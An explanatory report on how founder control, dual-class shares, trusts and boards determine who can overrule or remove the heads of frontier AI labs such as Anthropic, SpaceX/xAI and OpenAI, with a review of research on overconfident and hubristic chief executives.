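# Founder personality and concentrated power as a governance risk in frontier AI labs

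## Why would a founder's character or power be a safety matter?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the most advanced level of the day. Only a few exist, and several are under founder control, meaning that the founders have enough voting or appointment power that other shareholders cannot outvote them. Someone in each lab has to decide how hard to test a new model, which results count as worrying, and whether to release the model anyway. A bad decision may harm people who own no shares and have never used the product. So corporate governance, the rules that settle who runs a company and who can overrule that person, affects safety as well as profit.

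Both critics of AI labs and the people who run the labs have raised this issue. Renta (2025), in *Who Will Control AI?*, a paper for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, warned that control of AI may end up with "a few individuals" and not only with a few companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that "the governance of AI companies deserves a lot of scrutiny", according to Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026). Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reported Amodei's unease at how suddenly power in the industry had concentrated. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* similarly favours broadly distributed power over power in the hands of a few companies, governments or individuals. Such statements are easy to make, and none of them is evidence that anybody's character or voting power has made a model less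 safe. Knowing how a company makes decisions helps in recognising what would count as evidence.

### What a board does

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, and the board chooses the chief executive. The details depend on where the company incorporates, which for large American companies has usually been Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the business or directs those who do, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. The state's guide, *The Delaware Way*, lists hiring and firing executives among the board's ordinary decisions. Fan and Nguyen (2025) explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that venture capital investors in a start-up usually ask for board seats in return for their money, and so have a say in who runs the company.

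A majority of the board can dismiss the chief executive but not a fellow director. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains that only shareholders can remove directors, and that they generally need no reason. A majority shareholder cannot bypass the board and appoint executives directly. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015) describes a ruling against a shareholder who tried.

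A founder's majority of the votes therefore protects them from dismissal only indirectly. The board could lawfully dismiss the founder, but the founder could then replace the directors with people who would reverse the decision. Directors who expect this have little reason to attempt a dismissal.

The charter can, however, let a particular class of shareholders elect certain directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. It can also give some directors more votes than others. Such provisions allow a trust or nonprofit to choose mission directors to protect the company's public purpose, and a founder's ordinary majority cannot remove them at will.

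Directors owe the company and its shareholders duties of loyalty and care. Loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of their own, and it includes a good-faith effort to see that managers obey the law. Care means making informed decisions. According to the State of Delaware's guide, directors should also review what management gives them critically "and not accept it blindly". But under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly, and a breach of the duty of care typically requires gross negligence. The Delaware Code also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. A board that approved a dangerous release because the chief executive's report was reassuring would probably have met its legal duty, provided the directors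 had seen no reason to doubt the report.

### How a minority owner can hold a majority of the votes

At most listed companies, each share carries one vote. In a dual-class structure, one class of shares carries more votes per share than another, often 10 and sometimes 50, according to *Supervoters and Stocks*, a guide from FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Founders and managers usually hold the class with more votes.

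In a hypothetical company with 100 shares, the founder owns 10 shares with ten votes each, and other people own the remaining 90 with one vote each.

- Founder: 10 shares × 10 votes = 100 votes
- Everyone else: 90 shares × 1 vote = 90 votes
- Founder's portion: 100 ÷ 190 = 52.6%

The founder wins every vote that needs a simple majority but bears a tenth of any loss in the company's value. A founder whose shares carry *k* votes each has a majority once the founder's stake passes 1/(*k* + 1) of the company. That threshold is about 9.1% with ten votes a share and just under 2% with fifty. The Ford family lacks a majority but has 40% of the votes at the carmaker with 4% of the equity, according to the Institute of Directors' *What are dual-class shares?*.

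Share structures with unequal voting rights used to be unusual in the United States. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) found that about 10% of companies going public in 2000 had them, compared with about 35% in 2025, and that the recent growth was mostly among venture-backed technology firms led by their founders. The usual justification is that founders can pursue long projects without shareholders pressing them for quarterly profits. *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* (Tian, 2026) says that Warren Buffett and the founders of Alphabet, Google's parent, used such power to make decade-long bets that paid off, but that it entrenched failure at many other companies. Some charters contain a sunset clause, which ends the special votes after a set time or event.

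The founder in the example also has enough votes to make the company a controlled company, which NYSE's *Listed Company Manual* (2026) defines as one in which an individual, a group or another company holds more than 50% of the votes for directors. Such a company does not need a majority of independent directors (directors with no material tie to the company), and it is exempt from the rules on independent committees for nominating directors and setting executives' pay. Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that on both the NYSE and Nasdaq, directors of controlled companies must still hold regular sessions without management present.

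Some AI labs are public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines these as for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. The form dates from 2013, but no court had ruled on its directors' duties until July 29, 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes that case, in which shareholders objected to a financing that would have raised investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. The court dismissed the claims and held that directors who sell control of a public benefit corporation must balance all three interests and cannot seek only the best price.

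This gives a board more permission than obligation to put safety ahead of profit. Directors could hold back a profitable model because it might hurt people, and they could defend that decision to shareholders who complained. But the statute gives the public no right to make them do so. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and they need 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, a stake worth at least $2 million if that is less. The form also leaves the founder's 52.6% unchanged.

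### Traits, formal power and missing challenge

Complaints about powerful founders tend to run three different things together.

Management researchers have studied overconfidence, hubris and narcissism in leaders. Overconfidence is a measured tendency to overrate one's own prospects or the precision of one's own judgement. Hubris is an exaggerated self-confidence that success, praise and power often feed. Narcissism in this research is a trait score that researchers infer from signs of self-importance, not a clinical diagnosis. Formal power is separate from these traits. It consists of votes, board seats and rights of appointment, which anyone can look up in a charter. Internal challenge is disagreement from directors or staff that reaches the decision-maker and can change the decision. It can be missing for reasons that have little to do with the leader.

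A risky trait and the power to act on it can each occur alone. For example, a hired chief executive might be wildly overconfident about every forecast but own almost no stock. The board might have twice made this person postpone a launch, and the head of testing might report directly to the directors. The overconfidence would do limited harm because the executive has little of what researchers call managerial discretion, the freedom to turn a personal judgement into company action.

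A founder with 60% of the votes might be cautious by temperament, pay a team to argue against each release, and cancel two releases after losing the argument, even though nobody could force the founder to listen. This founder has formal power without the trait, and the company has real internal challenge, but only for as long as the founder tolerates it.

In a third company, the chief executive is modest, holds no special shares and would welcome bad news, but none reaches the top. Bonuses depend on the launch date, a middle manager trims the test reports, and the directors see twelve slides a quarter. Appointing a humbler chief executive or abolishing dual-class shares would not fix this.

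Executive dominance means that one executive can decide major matters and no one can stop or reverse the decision. An executive can reach it most easily through votes, but can also reach it without them. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees then threatened to leave, according to Fan and Nguyen, and Altman was back within days.

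### From a dominant leader to a safety failure

The worry about dominant leaders becomes testable if one spells out how the harm would come about. It takes three steps:

1. The leader misjudges a risk.
2. People who see the risk stay silent, or speak up and are ignored.
3. Nobody can block the decision.

Suppose a lab's testers find that a new model will, with some coaxing, help an amateur break into a hospital's network. The founder, who is also chief executive, thinks the test is unrealistic and that a rival will ship something similar within a month. Two testers disagree, but the last person who held up a launch no longer runs a team, so they label their finding "preliminary". One director asks about it and wants a delay, but the founder chose the other directors and they do not want a fight, so the lab releases the model.

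All three steps have to happen, so good practice at any one of them would have stopped this release. But the steps are not independent. In an invented example, a leader misjudges one serious risk in five, warnings fail half the time, and the board fails to block half of the bad decisions that reach it. The result is a failure for 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%, of serious risks. If the same leader has full control, staff grow more careful about what they say, so warnings fail 80% of the time, and no one can block a decision. With the leader's judgement unchanged, the failure rate more than triples to 0.2 × 0.8 × 1, or 16%.

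The most useful studies for putting real numbers on misjudgement would measure a leader's overconfidence before anyone knows the outcome, then check whether overconfident leaders underestimate hazards more often than their peers do. Evidence that they borrow more or buy more companies would be weaker support, because a taste for financial risk may not carry over to safety. This step of the argument would fail as a claim about character if overconfidence did not predict decisions, or if the whole field misjudged AI risks in the same way, because it would then hardly matter who was in charge. Incentives could also lead someone who judges a risk correctly to play it down. Axios' summary of Amodei's essay includes the warning that the money and power at stake will tempt AI companies' leaders to do this and to hide red flags.

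It is harder to study whether staff stay silent under dominant leaders. After a disaster, investigators nearly always find somebody who saw it coming, partly because large organisations produce warnings all the time and most are not followed by a disaster. Convincing evidence would compare companies and show that well-founded warnings are withheld or ignored more often under dominant leaders than under others. If staff spoke up just as freely under both, or if no one inside had seen the danger, the case against dominance would lack a link between the leader's power and the disaster.

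The best evidence that a leader's power can block intervention would be cases in which someone who understood the danger tried to stop a decision and failed because the leader held the votes or had picked the directors. A controlling founder who tried to push a decision through and lost would count against it. So, to a degree, would a board that had every power it needed and did not act, since more power would not have helped. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, draws this distinction between having a legal right to intervene and using it. Adams and Ferreira found no sign that chief executives of dual-class companies stay in office longer than others, which is some evidence against the assumption that special votes make leaders immovable. Their data are descriptive, though, and tenure is a crude measure of control, since a chief executive might leave after an average number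 of years without anyone having been able to overrule a single decision.

### The rival positions

People who accept most of this still disagree about where to look.

- Character matters most: who the leaders are, and what drives them, shapes what their companies do. VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, comes close to this view in treating the motives of the AI chiefs as a guide to their strategies and conflicts.
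- Structure matters most: an arrangement "has to work for the long term", as the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026), whoever happens to be in charge.
- Founder control protects safety: votes in the hands of founders who care about the risks shield a lab from investors who would rather ship, which is roughly the case that Anthropic makes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

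Both positions depend on character. The case for founder control depends on it heavily, because such control protects safety only if the founder has good judgement and keeps it. Adams and Ferreira argue that any arrangement that protects visionaries who are right will also protect those who are wrong. Formal governance structures depend on the character of the people appointed to oversee the company. Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the choice of trustees to oversee Anthropic "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

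Still, these views predict different things. If character matters most, a lab's conduct should change when its leader does, even if its charter stays the same. If structure matters most, changing the leader should make little difference and changing the charter should make a large one. If founder control protects safety, there should be cases in which a founder used their voting control to turn down a profitable release that investors wanted.

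## Who can outvote or remove the head of each frontier lab?

Testing those predictions first requires knowing who elects each lab's directors, who can dismiss its chief executive, and who could change these arrangements. Several labs have rewritten the usual rules on dismissing executives and directors, some to protect the person in charge and some to give outsiders a say.

### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides control between a trust and its seven co-founders. It went public in November 2026 with an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in all (Anthropic, 2026). Buyers received Class A shares, which carry one vote each but give them very little control.

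Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late version of its prospectus, describes two classes of stock that carry votes but no economic rights. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds Class T stock, which elects and removes a majority of the directors (four of seven, according to Stokel-Walker). The co-founders' holding company, the Founder LLC, owns a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on anything that goes to shareholders generally, including the election of the other three directors.

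The founders' voting power does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, and that a block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. Those figures imply that there are roughly 17 billion shares in total and that the founders together own about 10%. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If all seven did so, they would own about 2% of Anthropic and still cast 50.1% of the votes, and issuing more stock would not reduce their share of the votes.

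Amazon and Google, Anthropic's biggest commercial partners, have no more say than small investors because they hold mainly Class N shares, which carry votes only where the law requires them. Before the listing, investors with preferred shares could elect one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital, but the founders' share now controls that seat too.

No founder can cast the Class F votes alone. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the holding company's members as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. When the remaining founders cannot reach a majority, the votes generally follow the Class A shareholders' split. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs the support of three of the other six for a majority.

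The Class F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, each departure leaves fewer founders in control of the same 50.1%. Four people can direct it while all seven founders remain, three when five remain, and two when three remain. Without buying any shares, one of today's seven founders could become one of two people who decide every general shareholder vote.

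#### Could the trust get rid of Amodei?

The trust cannot dismiss a chief executive itself. Popular AI noted that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they would have to act through the directors they appoint. Four of the seven votes would be enough, but the trust has less control over the fourth vote than over the other three.

The board was also short of a director when Anthropic filed to go public. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) examined the charter in force that October and identified three directors elected by the trust: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other directors were the two Amodeis and Razavi.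 If the six had split along those lines, a motion to dismiss Dario Amodei would have failed 3–3. The charter let the chief executive break ties except when they had a conflict of interest, which would presumably include a vote on their own job.

Filling the vacancy would not fully settle the matter. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, described a special rule for one of the trust's four directors, the "designated" director. When the trust nominates this person, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold its approval and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

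If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei while all four of their directors still supported him, they could immediately replace three of the four. The three new directors would then face three elected by the founders, and the designated director would have the deciding vote. If the nominating committee refused to replace that director, a staff vote would decide the dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That seems right for a fight over the deciding seat, but the founders cannot count on winning, because staff who shared the trustees' worries could vote with them and the co-founders do not get the Class E shares that Anthropic created for employees' votes.

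On paper, Anthropic is under founder control but does not meet the definition of executive dominance. The chief executive cannot win a shareholder vote without the support of other founders, and directors whom the founders did not elect can remove the chief executive if they vote together.

#### Who chooses the trustees, and who could end the trust?

The trustees elect their own successors for one-year terms, according to loops, who cites Anthropic's published account. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that the trust had made the appointment and that trustees hold no equity in the company. However, the founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said that this could either preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

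Four of the five seats were filled in late October. Besides Bernanke, the trustees were Neil Shah, who chairs the trust and runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic originally described the trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four made their name in AI safety, which partly supports Mowshowitz's complaint that the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Trustees do not need to understand a model's test results to notice that a chief executive has misled the board, but they might struggle to tell whether the tests were any good.

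The trust could not elect a majority of directors at first. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described the original plan, which gradually increased the number of directors the trust would elect. The trust's Class T stock has no expiry date. loops found no provision in the October charter that would let other shareholders override the trust. Converting Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes.

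Another route probably exists outside the charter. Anthropic has said that sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. loops presumed that this mechanism is in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. Nor was a separate voting agreement, which loops thought might bind the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. If the founders' 50.1% counts towards the supermajority, outside shareholders could never reach the threshold on their own, and the founders would have a veto over any attempt to abolish the trust. If it does not, a few large investors might be able to abolish the trust without the founders.

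Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL. Investors who dislike the company's direction can then usually replace only about a third of the directors who answer to them in a given year. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. If Class T stock went to someone who did not share the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

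### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX now controls xAI, the lab that makes the Grok models. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1 ahead of its public offering, dates its acquisition of xAI to February 2 and treats the two as companies under common control. Elon Musk is SpaceX's founder, chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman.

The prospectus gives Class A shares one vote each and Class B shares ten. The classes vote together on most matters, but Class B holders elect a majority of the board by themselves. Musk controls that majority as long as he holds most of the Class B votes, and the remaining seats as long as he holds most of the combined votes.

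investingLive (2026) put Musk's share of the votes at 85.1%, while a letter from fund overseers that Fortune (2026) described put it at 79%, with 42% of the equity. Either figure is far more than he needs to win an ordinary vote.

SpaceX departs furthest from normal practice in protecting Musk's job. A controlling founder's board can normally at least try to dismiss the founder, but SpaceX's directors cannot. Wang and Binnie, two Reuters reporters who saw an extract of the filing in April, found that Musk can be removed from the board or as chief executive and chairman only "by the vote of Class B holders". The fund overseers pointed out that his removal would therefore require his own vote.

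He could still control the separate class vote after losing his majority of all votes. Suppose the company in the earlier example has ten Class B shares with ten votes each and 90 Class A shares with one vote each, and its founder owns only six Class B shares. The founder would have 60 of the 190 total votes, less than a majority, but would still hold a majority of the Class B shares.

- All votes: 60 ÷ 190 = 31.6%
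- Class B votes: 60 ÷ 100 = 60%

Other shareholders could outvote this founder on an ordinary resolution and elect a minority of the board. But with 6% of the equity, the founder would still choose most of the directors and block any attempt at removal. In the filing that Wang and Binnie saw, SpaceX told investors that Musk could likewise continue to control the election and removal of most directors if he kept a significant part of his Class B stock for a long time.

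SpaceX also planned to use the exemptions available to a controlled company, so most of its directors would not have to be independent, meaning free of material ties to the company. The exemption adds only a little to Musk's power, because his votes would let him choose and replace independent directors anyway. But it does remove an easy way to have someone without a job or contract at stake present when the board discusses a risk.

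Anthropic is also a controlled company. KSL attributes this to the trust's power over the board, since the exchange's test is based on votes for directors. Anthropic uses the exemption more sparingly, to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. This is a small departure from the usual rules, but it may matter in a crisis because it gives a founder a vote on whether to challenge the trust over its designated director.

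Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (2026) argued that investors who trust Musk's business judgement should still worry, because the charter and the choice of Texas law also leave him free to decide how much of the gains go to himself. That argument is about money, but Musk's control also covers safety decisions at xAI. Nobody on SpaceX's board can overrule him and expect the decision to stand, and any change to SpaceX's governance rules that needs shareholders' approval also needs his. Of all the labs, SpaceX most closely fits the definition of executive dominance, however Musk uses his power.

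### OpenAI

At OpenAI, a nonprofit has the power over the board that a founder has at SpaceX. OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of that corporation but can appoint and remove all of its directors, and the investors who own the other 74% cannot vote them out. Stokel-Walker reports that a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general confirmed the foundation's authority.

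Sam Altman, the chief executive, does not control enough votes to prevent his removal. A majority of the company's directors could dismiss him, and if they refused, the Foundation could replace them with directors who would. The Foundation's safety committee can also directly halt a model's release.

The weakness is that many of the Foundation's directors are also directors of the company. Having one board supervise another helps most when different people review the decision. If a director votes for a release on the company's board, and the Foundation later reviews whether that board acted responsibly, the director will be judging their own vote. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, worries about the commercial temptation for people in both roles: "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still considers the arrangement stronger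 than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants.

Two members of the OpenAI Foundation's board have no vote on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board as an observer. Both can review the company's decisions without having voted for them, but they cannot outvote the directors who sit on both boards and make up most of the Foundation's board.

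The Foundation has no shareholders, so no outsider can vote its directors out. State attorneys general supervise it and negotiated 21 days' notice of major changes to its rights over the company. The notice doesn't give them a veto, but three weeks is long enough to prepare an objection or go to court. Altman's position depends on whether the directors are willing to remove him and whether the company would hold together if they did. His dismissal and return in 2023 showed that the legal power to remove a chief executive may not be enough to make the removal last.

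### Meta, Alphabet and Alibaba

Meta has a more conventional form of founder control. Mark Zuckerberg, its chairman and chief executive, held about 61% of the votes according to the company's 2025 proxy statement, mostly through Class B shares with ten votes each. The board could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then use his votes to replace the directors.

In 2025, Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held slightly more than half the votes. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had no comparable block, so the board or the founders could remove him. Demis Hassabis, who heads Alphabet's main AI lab, Google DeepMind, answers to Alphabet's management. He co-founded DeepMind, but that gives him no votes with which to resist dismissal. Hassabis and Zuckerberg are both founders in charge of labs, but only Zuckerberg controls the parent company's board.

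Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models in China, uses appointment rights instead of extra votes. Its 2014 prospectus gave the Alibaba Partnership, a group drawn mostly from its own senior managers, the right to nominate a simple majority of the directors. Shareholders vote on the nominees, but if they reject one, the partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. Changing this right takes 95% of the votes at a shareholders' meeting. As with Anthropic's trust, a small group that ordinary shareholders cannot easily displace fills most of the board, but the partnership's members are insiders.

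### Have these structures changed what the labs do?

If formal structure mattered a great deal, labs with such different arrangements ought to behave differently. Lévesque (2026), who teaches law at Queen's University in Canada, examined this question in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute. The report compares the legal forms and practices of Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation, with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, both between companies and over time. OpenAI is useful for the comparison over time because it has been a nonprofit, then a hybrid that capped investors' profits, and now a public benefit corporation.

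Lévesque concluded that all three companies end up following the market and choose money over mission when the two conflict. They do so because training and running advanced models costs so much that every lab has to keep raising capital, whatever its charter promises. Anthropic's amended filing from early November, which Lévesque cites, disclosed an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

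This is evidence against the view that a well-designed charter is enough to protect safety, and weaker evidence that charters make no difference. With only three companies, all American and all competing for the same customers and chips, a modest effect of structure would be very hard to see. OpenAI's need for money grew while its structure changed, so it is hard to tell which altered its behaviour. A study of public conduct will also miss any release that a board privately talked management out of. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the limited information companies have to publish makes it hard to know how well they are governed.

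The comparison also sorts companies by legal form, not by whether anyone can overrule the chief executive. None of the three chief executives personally holds a majority of the votes, and the comparison leaves out SpaceX and Meta, where one person does. Lévesque's report came out on November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, so it covers conduct from before there was any record of how the founders' 50.1% worked in a public company. It therefore provides little evidence about whether a lab becomes less safe when its chief executive cannot lose a vote.

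### The labs side by side

The table lists only formal powers. The Meta and Alphabet entries reflect the companies' positions in 2025, and the Alibaba entry is based on its 2014 prospectus.

| Company | Who fills the board | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who could change the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust elects four of seven directors, with a possible employee vote on one of them. The founders' share elects three. | A majority of the board. The trust's four directors are enough if they agree. | The founders' share decides general shareholder votes. Changing the trust takes its consent or a large supermajority of shareholders. |
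| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk, through Class B shares for most seats and combined votes for the rest. | Class B holders, and so Musk himself. | Musk, on anything that needs shareholders' approval. |
| OpenAI | The Foundation appoints every director, and many people sit on both boards. | A majority of the company's board, which the Foundation can replace. | Probably the Foundation's board, with notice to state attorneys general of major changes to its rights. |
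| Meta | Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes. | The board, though Zuckerberg could then replace it. | Zuckerberg, on most matters that need shareholders' approval. |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Page and Brin, if they vote together. | The board. Alphabet's management can replace DeepMind's head. | Page and Brin, if they vote together, on most matters that need shareholders' approval. |
| Alibaba | The partnership of managers nominates a majority, and shareholders vote on the nominees. | The board. | Shareholders with 95% of the votes at a meeting. |

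## Do overconfident and powerful chief executives take more risk?

AI labs are too few, and most are too new, for researchers to test statistically whether a founder who cannot lose a vote takes more risks than other leaders. But studies of thousands of chief executives in other industries have found that those who appear overconfident buy more companies and make bolder investments than their peers, and that companies with powerful chief executives have more extreme results, both good and bad. On average, though, overconfidence seems to help shareholders slightly, which complicates any argument that boards should avoid hiring overconfident people.

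### Measuring a trait from a distance

Few chief executives will take a personality test for a researcher, so most studies infer their traits from share dealings, press coverage and annual reports. Schumacher, Keck and Tang (2020), in *Biased interpretation of performance feedback*, distinguish three forms of overconfidence: excessive certainty about one's beliefs, a belief that one is better than other people, and an inflated view of one's ability. These need not go together, so the head of a lab might judge its rivals realistically and still be far too sure that its safety tests had missed nothing.

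Many studies use a measure of overconfidence that Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions*, built from share options. An option lets an executive buy a share at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant, for up to ten years. Ordinary investors do best to wait before using an option, because the share price may rise further and they can spread their money across other investments. But chief executives already depend on one company for their job and much of their wealth, they cannot sell the options, and the law stops them from betting against the shares to offset the risk. A cautious executive would therefore use the options once the price has risen far enough, sell the shares and invest the proceeds elsewhere.

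Suppose a chief executive has options to buy 10,000 shares at $20 each, and the shares trade at $50 as the options enter their final year.

- Profit from using them now: ($50 − $20) × 10,000 = $300,000
- Rise above the option price: ($50 − $20) ÷ $20 = 150%

Malmendier and Tate classify a chief executive as overconfident if they ever hold an option into its final year when the share price is at least 40% above the exercise price. For an option with a $20 exercise price, that means a share price of $28 or more. The 40% threshold comes from a model of an executive who dislikes risk and has about two-thirds of their wealth in company stock.

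If this executive waits and the price falls to $44, the options will yield $240,000. Exercising them earlier and putting the $300,000 in an index fund that rose 5% would have yielded $315,000, so waiting will have cost $75,000. Overconfidence could explain the delay, but so could inside knowledge, a taste for risk, a wish to postpone a tax bill, or procrastination.

Malmendier and Tate tested these alternatives. Executives with good inside information should have profited from waiting, but on average the late exercisers did no better than they would have with an index fund. Over 68% of them had made other trades in their personal portfolios in the two years before the final year, which makes neglect less likely. Tax might explain why they kept the options, but not why they bought other companies. A taste for risk is harder to rule out, although it does not explain why these executives preferred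 to pay for acquisitions with cash instead of shares.

The measure also biases comparisons of companies' performance. An executive whose shares have fallen from $20 to $15 has no profit to take, so those options cannot mark them as overconfident, however unrealistic their plans. The "overconfident" group therefore starts with a record of rising share prices. Malmendier and Tate addressed this with a second version of the measure, which compares only executives whose shares had already risen by at least 67%, and still found the link with acquisitions.

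They also searched the business press for articles that called a chief executive "confident" or "optimistic", and for articles that used "cautious", "frugal" or "steady" instead. This gave similar results, but there were few such articles. On average, each type appeared less than once per executive every ten years. Other researchers have used different signs of overconfidence, each of which has its own alternative explanations.

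| Sign | Trait inferred | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping valuable options until they are about to expire | Overconfidence | Inside knowledge, tax, a taste for risk, procrastination |
| Buying the company's shares and then losing money on them | Overconfidence | Bad luck |
| Profit forecasts that turn out too high | Overconfidence | An attempt to reassure investors |
| Rating the company's results above its actual figures | Hubris | A different idea of what counts as a good result |
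| Praise in the press | Hubris | Real ability, or good publicists |
| Far higher pay than the second-ranking executive | Hubris or narcissism | Power over the board, or a junior deputy |
| A large solo photograph in the annual report | Narcissism | A designer's choice, or a good year |

Relative pay is especially hard to interpret because it reflects both character and power. A chief executive who dominates the board may secure far more pay than any colleague without being vain. If highly paid executives take more risks, researchers cannot tell whether the reason is self-importance or the lack of anyone to stop them.

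The usual index of executive narcissism, which is based on photographs, press releases and pay, may partly measure how well the company is doing. In simulations, 601 volunteers and then 97 managing directors played a chief executive and made choices such as the size of their picture in the annual report. Their index scores correlated only moderately with their scores on a standard narcissism questionnaire, and the same person's index score changed with the company's financial results. Some of the apparent effect of narcissism on performance could therefore arise because company results influence the index.

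### Buying other companies

Acquisitions are convenient to study because they are large, have a clear date and usually involve the chief executive directly. Malmendier and Tate followed 394 large American companies from 1980 to 1994. Chief executives who held their options too long, which the paper treats as a sign of overconfidence, made at least one acquisition in 108 of 662 company-years, or about 16%. The others did so in 343 of 3,249, or about 11%. This gap of about six percentage points is the paper's headline result of 65% higher odds of an acquisition under overconfident executives.

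Investors also reacted worse to late exercisers' acquisitions. In the three days around an announcement, the buyer's shares lost 0.90% relative to the market if the chief executive was a late exerciser and 0.12% otherwise. Late exercisers were about 11% of the chief executives but accounted for nearly half of the losses to buyers' shareholders around merger bids. Longer tenure and more frequent deals explain part of this disproportion, but not all of it, since late exercisers were in charge for 17% of the company-years and about a quarter of the years with an acquisition.

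These executives kept more of their own money in the company than was sensible, which suggests that they believed in their decisions and were not enriching themselves at shareholders' expense. A larger stake might therefore not have made them more careful. Hietala, Kaplan and Robinson, in *What is the Price of Hubris*, estimate that the media company Viacom overpaid for Paramount by more than $2 billion in 1994, although its chief executive owned about three-quarters of Viacom. They could not tell whether the cause was overconfidence or the private benefits of owning a film studio. But if it was overconfidence, the case weakens the argument that founders will be careful because they have so much to lose, since a large stake only gives them a reason to avoid mistakes they can see.

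Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick reported in 1997 that, among 106 large acquisitions, buyers paid higher premiums over the market price when the chief executive had recently enjoyed good results and press praise, or scored highly for self-importance. The link was stronger where many directors were company insiders and where the chief executive also chaired the board. *Toads and acquisitions* (2008), a blog post by a former colleague of Hayward, puts the effect of each highly favourable article at 4.8%, or $48 million on a billion-dollar purchase.

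Later studies only partly agree. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2008) found that overconfident buyers paid more than others, particularly when the head of the target company was also overconfident. But *Performance deviations and acquisition premiums* (2016) found that celebrity chief executives tended to pay smaller premiums, except when their company's performance differed from the industry average. Fame is probably a poor proxy for hubris, since some executives are famous because they are good at their jobs.

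### Other kinds of risk

Jiatao Li and Yi Tang studied hubris using surveys of 2,790 Chinese manufacturers in 2000. According to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, they asked chief executives how well their companies had performed over the previous six months and compared the answers with the companies' actual return on assets. The more the executives overrated their results, the more likely they were to make risky investments, such as in new technology.

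The effect depended on how free the chief executive was to act. It was stronger when the chief executive also chaired the board, and in competitive or unpredictable markets. It was weaker in older, larger and state-owned companies, and where the government had appointed the chief executive. Frontier labs are mostly young and operate in a competitive, unpredictable market, so the same hubris would probably have more effect there than at an old manufacturer. However, the measure of risk was investment in technology, and a company can invest heavily in technology while testing it carefully.

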